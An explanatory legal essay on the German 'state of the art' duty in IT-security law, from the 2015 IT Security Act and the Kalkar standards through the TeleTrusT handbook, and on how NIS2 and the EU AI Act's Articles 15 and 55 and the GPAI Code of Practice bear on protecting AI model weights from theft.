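# The German "Stand der Technik" duty in IT-security law and the security of AI models

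## What German law requires of critical infrastructure operators

Since 2015, German law has required operators of critical infrastructure, such as waterworks, hospitals and payment systems, to secure their information technology to the "Stand der Technik", or state of the art. Attackers and defenders change their methods faster than parliament can amend a statute, so the legislature tied the duty to a standard that changes with the technology and left the specific measures open. Companies that hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who copies them run it, face the same rapid changes in attack and defence, which raises the question of what a similar law would require of them.

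### The duty of 2015

The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Erhöhung der Sicherheit informationstechnischer Systeme* (2015), or IT Security Act, added §8a, which bound operators of critical infrastructure, to the BSIG, the act that governs the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). To count as critical, a facility had to belong to one of seven sectors (energy, IT and telecommunications, transport, health, water, food, finance and insurance), and its failure had to threaten serious supply shortages or public safety. The Interior Ministry set numerical thresholds for each kind of service by regulation. For example, in waste disposal, a sector added later, a plant has counted as critical since April 2024 if it can treat 79,500 tonnes a year, according to ITAD (2025), the association of German waste incineration plants. About 83 of the association's 92 member plants are above that threshold.

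Operators had to take appropriate organisational and technical precautions against disruptions to the availability, integrity, authenticity and confidentiality of their IT. In a waterworks, availability means that the pump controls respond when staff need them, and integrity means that nobody can alter the chlorine dosage unnoticed. Authenticity means that a command comes from the engineer named as its sender, and confidentiality means that outsiders cannot see the network plans. The duty covered only systems that the infrastructure depended on to function, so the waterworks' recruitment website would normally fall outside it.

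The next sentence of §8a introduces the state of the art: "Dabei soll der Stand der Technik eingehalten werden" (operators "should" comply with it). In administrative law, a "soll" provision binds in the ordinary case and allows departure only in an atypical one, though in everyday German the word can sound like advice. Lawyers developed that reading mainly for provisions addressed to public authorities. Applied to §8a, it means that an operator below the state of the art needs a reason peculiar to its own situation, such as an old turbine controller that cannot run current login software. In the same act, the Bundestag set a weaker duty for providers of websites and other online services, who only had to "take account of" the state of the art.

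Under the duty's proportionality clause, precautions are appropriate if the effort they require is not out of proportion to the consequences of a failure or impairment of the infrastructure. On its wording, the clause is demanding in two ways. An operator cannot refuse a measure merely because its costs exceed the expected benefit; the costs must be out of proportion. They are also weighed against the consequences of a failure or impairment, which fall largely on the public, and the clause does not mention the operator's profits. Website providers again had a milder duty, owing only what was technically possible and economically reasonable for them.

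The act does not define the state of the art, but the government's explanatory memorandum does. It describes it as the stage of development of advanced processes, facilities or modes of operation that makes the practical suitability of a measure for protecting the functioning of IT systems appear assured. For more detail, the memorandum refers to international, European and national standards. Because the definition requires "advanced" processes, operators cannot just do what everyone did ten years ago, but the "practical suitability" requirement means they need not use methods that exist only in a research paper.

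### Kalkar and the three standards

German lawyers read this definition as the middle level in a ranking of three formulas by which a legislature can bind companies to technical progress. The classic account of the three formulas is in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), cited in German as BVerfGE 49, 89. The case concerned a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia, which received a first construction permit in December 1972. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. The state's higher administrative court thought parliament should have put more concrete criteria for such reactors in the Atomic Energy Act, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court, which upheld the act.

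The lowest standard is the generally accepted rules of technology. To apply it, an authority or judge only has to find out what most practitioners think. *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (Marburger, 1981) describes these rules as methods tried and proven in practice. As the court noted, however, they lag behind developing technology.

The state of the art avoids that lag because it requires neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice. This makes it harder for courts and agencies to establish the relevant facts, because they can no longer rely on the prevailing view among practitioners and have to judge for themselves whether a newer method works. Marburger adds a limit that anticipates the wording of the 2015 memorandum. A solution need not have prevailed in the market, but experimental testing must make its practical suitability appear assured.

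The highest standard is the "state of science and technology", which the Atomic Energy Act uses. It requires the precautions that are necessary according to the latest scientific knowledge, even if engineers cannot yet build them. In that case, the authority has to refuse the licence. According to Marburger, research by outsiders counts in principle as much as the prevailing view, but an untested theory does not count.

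A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that engineers at a waterworks log in from home to adjust the pumps.

- Under the generally accepted rules of technology, an encrypted connection with a password and a one-time code might suffice, if most utilities work that way and have done well with it.
- Under the state of the art, the operator might have to issue hardware keys that defeat fake login pages, because tests and early users have shown that they work, even if most utilities have not bought them.
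- Under the state of science and technology, the inquiry would start from the research. If it showed that only a gateway with mathematically proven software could keep a capable attacker out, and no such gateway existed for pump controls, the waterworks would have to end remote access altogether.

The last outcome suggests why the nuclear formula would fit badly here, though this is an inference, not a reason the legislature gave. Society can do without one more reactor, but it cannot switch off the water supply until security research catches up, and §8a exists to prevent such interruptions. Marburger made a similar point about energy: where an activity is economically indispensable, safety demands that ignore economic conditions can endanger the goods they are meant to protect.

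The role of cost is the most contested point in the ladder of standards. Read literally, the Kalkar decision limits the highest standard only by the limits of human knowledge, regardless of cost. Marburger doubted that the judges could have meant this, because engineers with unlimited money can improve almost any level of safety, so the duty would never end. In his view, even under nuclear law, effort must be weighed against benefit in the grey zone between tolerable risk and clear danger, with safety taking priority in cases of doubt. The legislature settled the question for IT security by writing such a weighing into §8a.

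### Why the term stays open

"Stand der Technik" is an "unbestimmter Rechtsbegriff", an open legal term that authorities and courts interpret case by case. The Federal Constitutional Court defended the use of such terms on grounds of safety. It reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and the protection of fundamental rights, and that some legal uncertainty is tolerable where parliament could otherwise pass only impractical rules or none. The court acknowledged that in doing so the legislature leaves a "regulatory deficit" to the administration and the judges.

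*Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre* (2015), a paper by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), derives the general rule from this and later cases. Parliament must take the essential decisions itself, but may regulate in less detail where facts change quickly or where the answer depends on non-legal criteria that would overtax its members. Courts can fully review how an authority interprets an open term, so the BSI's view of what the state of the art is is not final.

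The obvious objection is that a company can be fined for missing a standard that no statute defines. Critics complained about such open terms long before IT-security law existed. Marburger reports that they called the terms empty, thought agencies and courts incapable of defining them, and argued that investors in large projects could no longer plan. They also argued that technical standards could not close the gap because they are not binding. Some critics wanted the details set out in binding regulations, while the jurist Rudolf Lukes proposed expert panels whose findings would have the force of law. The Kalkar decision does not fully answer the objection, because it concerned the licensing of a plant, and the Basic Law (the German constitution) requires more precision where the state punishes.

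Operators have some guidance on what "Stand der Technik" means. The explanatory memorandum names the kinds of standards to consult, and the IT-security association TeleTrusT published a handbook on the term in 2016. The term's interpretation can also adapt to new technology faster than a new statute could be passed. This reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, particularly in a young field with little settled practice. Following a respected standard is good evidence of compliance but does not guarantee it.

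The structure of the 2015 fines gave operators some further protection. The maximum fine was generally €50,000 and rose to €100,000 only if an operator disobeyed a BSI order to fix a security defect, so the BSI had to tell the company what was wrong before the higher maximum could apply. The penalty clause also referred to the sentence of §8a that requires appropriate precautions, not to the following sentence on the state of the art. Read that way, the offence is failing to take appropriate precautions, and the state of the art helps to decide whether precautions were good enough.

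### Sector standards and proof

§8a also gave operators a way to settle in advance what the duty required. They and their associations could propose a sector-specific standard, known by the German abbreviation B3S, and the BSI would decide on application whether it was suitable for meeting the requirements. The BSI had to involve the federal civil-protection office and the sector's own supervisor. An approved standard spells out the open term in a text that operators can follow and auditors can check against. Industry writes the first draft, which brings in people who know the plants. It also lets the companies that will bear the costs propose how strict the standard should be, subject to the BSI's review.

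Operators had to prove at least every two years, through security audits, examinations or certifications, that they met the requirements. They sent the BSI a list of these checks and any defects found. If there were defects, the BSI could demand the full results and, with the agreement or involvement of the competent supervisor, order the defects fixed. The Bundestag closed the BSI's files on §8a to everyone except the parties to a proceeding, and allowed the BSI to answer other requests only if neither the operator's legitimate interests nor essential security interests stood in the way. These limits protect operators from attackers looking for weaknesses, but they also make it hard for a company to learn what the BSI accepted or rejected elsewhere, so public precedent forms slowly.

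Energy followed a different model from the start. §8a did not apply to energy networks and plants, public telecommunications networks or licensed nuclear plants, which all had their own regimes. The regulator had to publish a catalogue of security requirements for critical energy plants, and the law treated a plant as adequately protected if it followed the catalogue and documented this. The same statute thus dealt with changing technology in two ways, using an open term for most sectors and an official list for energy.

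In 2021 parliament took a step towards specific rules for the other sectors too, when the second IT Security Act made attack detection an explicit part of the duty under §8a from 1 May 2023. Operators had to run systems that continuously and automatically record and evaluate data from live operation to recognise threats. Whether the duty required such systems had previously been a matter of interpretation. The state of the art still determined how good they had to be.

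### The law since December 2025

A new BSIG replaced §8a on 6 December 2025. It implements NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, and extends regulation far beyond critical infrastructure, raising the number of regulated entities from about 4,500 to about 29,000. The act divides them into "especially important" and "important" entities, and operators of critical facilities count as especially important. A separate act of March 2026, which Schmidt (2026) discusses, implements the parallel EU directive on the resilience of critical entities.

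The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (Bundesregierung, 2025), estimated that the new rules would cost businesses €2.3 billion a year plus a one-time €2.2 billion, and would prevent about €3.6 billion of damage. The estimate of prevented damage deserves little weight. The government took an industry association's survey estimate of total cyber damage, spread it evenly over all companies with ten or more employees, and assumed that the rules would prevent half of it. It then multiplied the result by 14,500 companies, about half the number of entities that the act covers.

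The central duty is now in §30. Entities must take suitable, proportionate and effective measures, which "sollen den Stand der Technik einhalten" (should comply with the state of the art). §30 keeps the "soll" from 2015 but adds a statutory list of minimum measures from the directive, so the duty no longer rests solely on the open term "Stand der Technik". Proportionality now depends on factors such as the entity's size, its exposure to risk and the cost of implementation.

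Critical facilities face a stricter test under §31. For the systems that keep such a facility running, more expensive measures also count as proportionate, as long as the effort is not out of proportion to the consequences of a failure. This clause dates from 2015 and now applies only to the operators whose failure would hurt the public most. These operators must also continue to run attack-detection systems, and they must submit proof of compliance to the BSI every three years instead of every two.

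Fines have changed more than the wording of the duty. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025) allows fines of up to €10 million against especially important entities that fail to take the required measures, and up to €7 million against important ones. For entities with worldwide turnover above €500 million, the ceilings are 2 per cent and 1.4 per cent of turnover. Failure to provide the required proof can be fined up to €1 million, or up to €10 million if the fine is against the company itself. Managers can also be liable under §38, which, according to the law firm SZA (2026), applies where general company law has no liability rule. The €10 million ceiling for failing to take the required measures is two hundred times the basic maximum of 2015, and it applies without any prior order from the BSI. The objection about legal certainty has therefore become more serious,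 although the list of minimum measures now partly addresses it.

Federal bodies have more certainty about how to comply. Under §44, they must follow the BSI's standards and its IT-Grundschutz compendium, a detailed catalogue of safeguards that the BSI has to keep in line with the state of the art. A body that does so has fulfilled §30, unless the European Commission sets requirements that go further. Private companies can get comparable certainty only through an approved standard for their sector.

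## How the TeleTrusT handbook decides what counts as state of the art

A company whose sector has no approved standard must work out for itself what the state of the art requires. Many consult TeleTrusT's handbook, *State of the Art in IT Security*. It covers technical and organisational measures, from disk encryption to supplier management, and classifies the technical ones using the three levels from the Kalkar case.

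### Who writes it and what force it has

In 2015 TeleTrusT set up the task force that writes the handbook, according to TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*. The task force belongs to the association's legal working group. Tomasz Lawicki of the consultancy Capgemini and Karsten Bartels of the law firm HK2 lead the task force, according to the association's annual report, TeleTrusT (2025). The English version of the 2023 edition, TeleTrusT (2023), names 34 contributors. Nearly all work for security vendors, consultancies, testing companies or law firms. One works for a university of applied sciences, and none work for the BSI or any other regulator.

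New editions should appear every two years, with smaller revisions in between, according to TeleTrusT's *"State of the art" in IT security*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has cooperated on the publication since 2019, when English and Dutch versions first appeared. Udo Helmbrecht, then ENISA's director, spoke of the agency "contributing to this handbook" in the announcement of the English version, carried by PresseBox. The current edition came out in June 2025 and was available in all three languages by October, as Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025) reported.

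Neither ENISA's cooperation nor anything in the BSIG makes the handbook binding. TeleTrusT calls it a starting point that cannot replace technical or legal advice in the individual case. According to Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), however, auditors, purchasers and supervisors often refer to it, and authorities and courts will most likely rely on it too, though the law firm names no judgment that has done so. A company can also bind itself by contract to follow the handbook, for example by accepting a hospital's purchasing terms that require it.

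### Best on the market or proven suitable

TeleTrusT defines the state of the art as the "best performance of an IT security measure available on the market" for achieving the legal protection goals. These are the goals of the IT Security Act, such as keeping systems available and data confidential. The test is purely objective, so a hospital's tight budget may excuse it from buying a measure but does not affect whether that measure is state of the art.

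For TeleTrusT, a measure moves from research to the state of the art when it reaches market maturity, or at least when a vendor launches it. The government's 2015 memorandum instead counts an advanced method once its practical suitability appears assured. The two tests often give the same result, but each can accept a measure that the other excludes. A vendor might launch a product because it expects to find buyers, even if nobody has shown that the product stops attacks. That product could pass TeleTrusT's test and fail the memorandum's. A bank might build an attack-detection tool for its own network, test it for two years and never sell it. That tool could pass the memorandum's test, but it would fall outside TeleTrusT's definition because nobody else can buy it.

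In other areas of law, experts put more weight on testing. Germany's emission-control act defines "state of the art" in almost the same words as the memorandum. Liebert (2019), in *Technische Normen im deutschen Recht*, concludes from this wording that trials must already have shown a method to be fit for practical use. For workplace safety, the University of Wuppertal's *Stand der Technik und Verhältnismäßigkeit* also requires successful trials in practice.

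The handbook is not consistent on this point. Its general chapter on measures requires that a product "must have been tested successfully in practice", which a newly launched product may not have been. The two passages could be reconciled by applying the market rule to a kind of technology and the testing rule to the individual product, except when the kind of technology is itself new and none of its products has a track record yet. An operator that relies on a measure in its first months on sale would therefore be wise to keep test results on file. A court would start from the statute and the memorandum, and would treat the handbook as evidence at most.

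### How a measure gets its rating

The task force rates each technical measure on two dimensions: recognition by experts and proof in practice. For each dimension, the chapter's author answers a set of simple guiding questions. Each question has three possible answers, one for each level of the ladder, and the author must justify the one chosen. Because each question covers only part of the matter, the level depends on all the answers together. Each answer is worth a number of points, and the average for each dimension determines the measure's position on a chart, with proof in practice on the horizontal axis and recognition on the vertical axis.

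Research is on the left of the chart, before market entry. It can be at any height, because experts may already think highly of an idea that nobody has tried in practice. The state of the art begins at market entry. As a measure becomes standardised and proves itself, it moves towards the generally accepted rules of technology in the upper right. Measures that experts hardly recognise, or no longer recognise, are at the bottom.

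The two login methods from the waterworks example, a password with a one-time code and a hardware key that defeats fake login pages, show how the arithmetic works. Suppose each dimension has three questions, and each answer earns 1 point for research, 2 for state of the art and 3 for accepted rules. Suppose a measure counts as an accepted rule if both averages are above 2.5, and is excluded if its average for recognition is below 1.5. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from TeleTrusT.

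| Measure | Recognition by experts | Proof in practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code | 3, 3, 2 (average 2.7) | 3, 3, 3 (average 3.0) | Accepted rule |
| Hardware key | 3, 3, 2 (average 2.7) | 3, 2, 2 (average 2.3) | State of the art |
| One-time code, some years later | 1, 2, 1 (average 1.3) | 3, 3, 3 (average 3.0) | No longer usable |

Experts think equally well of the code and the key at first, but the code has a longer track record. If the author changed one of the key's answers on proof from 2 to 3, the key's average would rise to 2.7 and it would also count as an accepted rule. Because a single answer can decide the level, the written justifications are important. TeleTrusT concedes that although market entry is easy to spot, the line between the state of the art and the accepted rules is hard to draw.

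The handbook gives multi-factor authentication, which means logging in with more than one kind of proof, a single rating. UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), a set of slides from an Austrian consultancy with staff on the task force, lists that rating as state of the art. TeleTrusT notes that the methods are not all equivalent and tells companies to choose according to their protection needs. But a company that sends codes by text message can cite the same chapter as one that issues hardware keys, even though text-message codes are much more vulnerable to fake login pages.

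The definition also requires the best performance, but the two scoring dimensions measure reputation and track record. The task force assumes that a measure suits its purpose and does not check this further. It explains that it rates kinds of technology, not products, so each user has to judge whether a product fits. This is reasonable for disk encryption, which years of use have shown to be suitable. For a newly launched technology, it means that nobody has examined practical suitability, which is the core of the memorandum's test.

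A chapter's author first submits a short proposal, and the task force decides whether to take up the topic. IT-security experts then rate the full draft anonymously on an online platform. A panel discusses the results and makes the final decision, considering the scores and whether the draft is technically accurate and up to date. If the panel rejects a draft, it gives reasons, and the author can revise and resubmit. The task force also reassesses chapters after publication.

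The 2025 edition still uses the two dimensions, as CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33* notes. CyberCompare, a TeleTrusT member that evaluates security vendors, knows of no other publication that classifies measures this way.

### From research to withdrawal

A measure's level changes over its lifetime. It starts in research, enters the state of the art at market launch and becomes an accepted rule as it spreads and gains recognition. TeleTrusT's *Handreichung Stand der Technik* (2018) ended the sequence there. By 2023 the task force had added a fourth step for measures that experts no longer recognise, for example because attackers have compromised them or the manufacturer has ended support. Companies should no longer use these measures.

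The last row of the table shows such an exit for one-time codes. If criminals learned to capture the codes routinely through fake login pages, the codes' score for recognition by experts would fall from 2.7 to 1.3. Their score for proof in practice would stay at 3.0, because they have already been used in millions of logins. The codes would therefore move straight down the chart and exit despite their long record.

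Current encryption methods may also stop being state of the art. In 2023 TeleTrusT expected quantum computers to break them or at least halve their effectiveness. It advised companies to check their encryption regularly, for instance once a year, and to build systems that let them replace one method with another. UNINET's slides from April 2025 use post-quantum cryptography, the intended replacement, as a constructed example of something not yet state of the art. A sudden breakthrough by attackers could move an encryption method from the top of the chart to the bottom within days, and a handbook revised every two years would be out of date until the next edition.

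For operators, the life cycle means that installing updates is not enough. According to TeleTrusT, a company can prove that it follows the state of the art only by regularly comparing its measures with the alternatives on the market, using a transparent method. An old measure can pass this comparison. Disk encryption has been standard for years, but it is still the best available measure if nothing on sale better protects the data on a stolen laptop. An operator falls behind when a more effective alternative appears, as happened to operators using one-time codes when hardware keys appeared.

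Organisational measures, such as rules for handling suppliers, mostly fall outside this cycle. They are often proven written standards that hardly change, and the scoring method applies only to the technical chapters.

### Vendors, costs and a long catalogue

The companies that help write the handbook also sell much of what it recommends. CrowdStrike, for example, sells software that monitors laptops and servers for signs of an attack. Two of its employees contributed to the 2023 edition, which has a chapter on such software. When the task force rates a product category as state of the art, customers have a legal reason to buy it. CyberCompare recommends the handbook as an argument for security budgets and notes that some of the measures go far beyond what cyber insurers and the international standard ISO 27002 usually call for. One of these is monitoring the dark web, where criminals trade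 stolen data. Such measures would fit with vendors having inflated the list, but they don't prove it, because a state-of-the-art standard is supposed to go beyond common practice.

TeleTrusT's safeguards against bias are its published method, anonymous ratings and public discussion of its recommendations. These work better against favouritism towards one company than against an interest that all vendors share. Competitors will object to a chapter tailored to a rival's product, but all sellers in a category benefit from having a chapter on it. The panel consists of task-force members, and TeleTrusT does not state whether the anonymous raters come from outside. Unlike the sector-specific standards, the handbook is not reviewed by the BSI or any other authority.

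The handbook is, however, more transparent than the official route. After the BSI approved the first sector standard, for water and sewage, in August 2017, TeleTrusT complained that it was unclear which criteria the sector had used to choose its measures and which the BSI had used to approve them. An outsider who disagrees with a rating in the handbook at least knows which dimensions to dispute. The ratings do not bind the BSI or a court, so a company can still show that a different measure protects its systems just as well.

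The handbook also leaves out cost. The 2023 English edition says that TeleTrusT omitted the "performance audit", but this is a mistranslation of "Wirtschaftlichkeitsprüfung", a check of cost-effectiveness. TeleTrusT's reason is that only the individual company knows its protection needs and what a measure would cost it. The omission matches the law, which treats the state of the art and proportionality as separate questions. A measure's inclusion in the handbook therefore does not determine whether a particular company has to buy it. CyberCompare asks when the handbook helps anyone decide, since each company still has to weigh costs and benefits itself.

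The question matters more as the catalogue grows. It had 20 technical chapters in 2018 and 30 in 2023, alongside 12 organisational ones. The 2025 edition runs to about 140 pages, and its additions include cloud security platforms, business continuity, crisis management and AI-specific controls. Coverage remains uneven, and CyberCompare found only one sentence on penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The handbook is still much shorter than the BSI's IT-Grundschutz catalogue, which CyberCompare puts at about 4,000 pages and 1,100 concrete measures.

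A workshop exercise, UNINET's *Anwendbarkeit der TeleTrusT Handreichung zum „Stand der Technik" in der Praxis* (2025), shows how a small company might use the catalogue. Participants received a description of a fictional electronics manufacturer with 56 employees, two of them in IT. They had to identify its risks before looking for measures in the handbook. The model solution contains 14 items, including strong passwords, multi-factor authentication and separate network zones for different systems. The risk analysis largely determined which measures were selected, and the handbook described measures that experts consider current. The solution does not rank the 14 items or estimate their cost, so the two IT employees would still have to decide where to start. Clyde & Co advises companies to document such decisions, especially where they depart from best practice because of proportionality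 or limited resources.

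## State-of-the-art duties in NIS2 and the EU AI Act

Two EU laws could set security requirements for a company that develops AI models. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive that the new BSIG implements, applies to companies in listed sectors. The AI Act applies to companies that supply AI systems and models, whatever their sector. Both refer to the state of the art, but in weaker terms than German law, under which companies "should comply" with it.

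### Article 21 of NIS2

Article 21 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022) requires companies to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to the network and information systems they use for their operations or services. These measures must ensure a level of security appropriate to the risks, taking into account the "state-of-the-art", relevant European and international standards and the cost of implementation. Proportionality depends on the company's size and exposure, and on how likely and severe incidents would be, including their effects on society and the economy.

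A company that has to meet the state of the art breaches its duty if it falls below that level without a valid excuse. If it only has to take the state of the art into account, it must know the best proven measures and weigh them, but the legal test is whether its security matches the risk. Suppose a cloud provider's staff log in with one-time codes instead of hardware keys. Under the German wording, the provider needs a reason not to use the keys, such as disproportionate cost. Under Article 21 of NIS2, it can argue that the codes are good enough for what these accounts can reach. In practice the two duties differ less, because a provider with valuable systems will rarely be able to show that outdated protection is appropriate.

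On its wording, Article 21 could be the stricter rule when attackers regularly defeat the best proven measures, because a company that has installed all of them may still lack a level of security appropriate to the risk. Cost and proportionality limit how much more an authority could demand.

In 2015, the Bundestag drew the same distinction between infrastructure operators and website providers. NIS2 allows member states to set a higher level of security than it requires, so Germany could keep the stronger wording.

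The directive obliged the Commission to set more detailed requirements for cloud services, data centres and several other kinds of digital provider, which it did in October 2024 with Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. The regulation's annex expands the directive's ten minimum measures into specific rules on matters such as access rights, logging and physical security. Some rules apply only "where appropriate" or as far as feasible, and a company that leaves one out on that ground must document its reasons. These providers therefore depend less on the open term "state of the art" than a waterworks does.

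Under the implementing regulation, an incident is also significant if it can lead to the theft of trade secrets. Companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Unreleased model weights would normally be trade secrets, so a covered developer would probably have to report an intrusion that could have exposed them.

### Whether NIS2 covers AI developers

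The directive's two annexes list the sectors it covers, from electricity and banking to food and postal services, but AI model development is not among them. A company must normally also be at least medium-sized, which means 50 or more employees, or a turnover and balance-sheet total both above €10 million. The directive waives the size limit if disruption of a company's service could cause a significant systemic risk, but only for the listed types of company, so an authority could not use this exception to cover a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

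A developer can still come under the directive through its other activities. Annex I lists cloud computing providers. The directive defines cloud computing as a service that allows on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". The recitals include software and applications among these resources, and software as a service among cloud services. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet seems to fit this definition. Its customers open accounts without help from staff, its capacity grows with demand, and it processes each customer's requests separately on shared machines. But one can argue that a chatbot's users buy answers, not computing resources, and administer nothing. The case for coverage is stronger if customers can reserve capacity or train their own versions of the model.

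Annex I also lists data-centre services, but the recitals exclude in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. A developer would therefore not come under the directive merely because it trains models in its own data centres. That may change if it moves the data centres into a subsidiary. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that NIS2 has no "group privilege", so a company that runs data centres for its affiliates is likely within scope. The duty would then fall on the subsidiary, not necessarily on the company that develops the model.

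Less obviously, an AI company could count as a research organisation under Annex II of NIS2. According to the recitals, this category includes entities that focus on applied research or experimental development in order to exploit the results commercially. A young AI company that mainly trains models and plans to sell access to them fits this description. It fits less well once its main business is running a product.

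If the directive covers a developer for any of these reasons, the duty probably extends to the weights. The duty applies to all systems the company uses for its operations, and the directive defines these systems to include the data stored in them. Weights are stored data, and stealing them compromises their confidentiality, which makes the theft an "incident" under the directive. §8a was narrower because it protected only the systems that the infrastructure needed to function.

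Even then, the German wording might not apply. NIS2 assigns each cloud or data-centre provider to one member state, usually the one where it makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes them outside the Union, it is assigned to the member state where it carries out its security operations or, failing that, where it has the establishment with the most employees. A US developer with its European security team in Dublin would answer to the Irish authorities under Irish law.

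The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend NIS2 but leave this patchwork in place. It would extend NIS2 to providers of digital identity wallets and operators of undersea data cables, among others, but the scope changes it describes do not include AI developers. In *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, the law firm Morrison Foerster expects no material change to the core security duties.

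However, one proposed amendment could weaken the German rule by barring member states from adding technical, methodological or sectoral requirements where the Commission has issued detailed ones, as it has for cloud providers. Lawyers could then dispute whether the duty to comply with the state of the art is such an addition. In June 2026 Parliament was still preparing its first-reading position, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*.

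### Articles 15 and 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act has one cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. The act's explanatory *Recital 76*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives examples such as data poisoning, in which attackers tamper with training data. An attacker might plant false records so that the recruitment software rejects suitable applicants. Article 15 also mentions attacks on confidentiality, but it is mainly about whether the system works reliably, and copying the model's weights does not change how the system behaves.

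Article 8 of the EU AI Act requires providers to meet the requirements for high-risk systems while taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This phrase mixes two German legal standards, the state of the art and the generally accepted rules of technology. A new measure that has passed its tests but that few experts have adopted might therefore not count.

Article 55 is much more relevant to the theft of model weights. It binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs to this category. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to these duties, said they assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

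Article 55, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, requires these providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. *Recital 114*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, adds that the duty is the same whether a provider offers the model on its own or inside a product. *Recital 115*, on the same site, lists the dangers to consider, including accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets".

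Article 55 requires model evaluations to use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", but its cybersecurity clause does not mention the state of the art. A court could infer that the legislature left it out on purpose. Recital 115 supports that reading, because it recommends "adequate technical and established solutions", which sounds more like the generally accepted rules of technology.

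There is also a case for reading the state of the art into the word "adequate". If a model's theft could cause large-scale harm, protection far weaker than what others have proven to work is hard to call adequate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, uses the word this way in explaining a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. It describes safeguards against such images as adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The passage concerns a different duty, so it is only weak evidence for this reading of Article 55.

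The EU AI Act does not define the state of the art. The academic article *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art risk mitigation, and criteria for scaling cybersecurity and other controls to the risk.

### The security commitment in the Code of Practice

Providers may rely on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with Article 55. The Code's Safety and Security chapter keeps the article's word "adequate" but adds a procedure for applying it. A signatory first sets a security goal that specifies which attackers its protection must withstand. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do now and will soon be able to do. The Code does not expressly name foreign intelligence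 services, so the signatory must decide whether to expect them. This decision largely determines how demanding and expensive its security will be.

The signatory then adopts measures that meet the goal. An appendix lists these measures, which include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption in storage and in transit, strict limits on access, background checks on staff and independent security reviews. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

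The commitment ends for a model once its developer publishes the weights, since there is no longer anything to steal. It also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little that is not already free. As open models improve, more older closed models become exempt. The comparison can be difficult, because a closed model might be weaker overall but better at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. The exemption applies to the Code's commitment, and the text of Article 55 contains no such exemption.

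By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that do not sign are still bound by Article 55 but have to demonstrate compliance in some other way.

### The Code's definition of "state of the art"

The chapter's strongest statement on the subject is in its general principles, where signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them "to adopt at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. This exception depends only on the risk, whereas German law excuses a company when the cost is disproportionate. The word "often" leaves a signatory some room to argue that the state of the art is not required in a particular case.

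The Code defines the state of the art as the "forefront" of relevant research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore reads the commitment to a state-of-the-art safety framework as requiring developers to meet and exceed best practice. The Code defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. It roughly matches the generally accepted rules of technology, although it rests on the views of perhaps a dozen companies rather than those of a whole profession.

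The Code's state of the art is above that level and probably lies between the German state of the art and the state of science and technology. Its definition includes the forefront of research and does not require that a measure's practical suitability appear assured.

Another part of the chapter resembles reactor licensing even more closely. Signatories may continue to develop or sell a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. But they make this judgment themselves, using criteria they have set.

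The measures in the chapter look less advanced than the definition requires. The European Commission (2025) describes them as "concrete state-of-the-art practices", but *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* compared a late draft of the Code with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. Companies may not do everything they promise in these documents, but measures that five companies had already written down are closer to best practice than to the forefront. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes the chapter as a possible "minimum standard of practice".

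### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Applies from | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Article 21, through German law | 6 December 2025 | BSI |
| AI Act Article 55, models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | European Commission |
| AI Act Article 55, older models | 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
| AI Act Article 15, standalone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Mainly national authorities |
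| AI Act Article 15, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Mainly national authorities |

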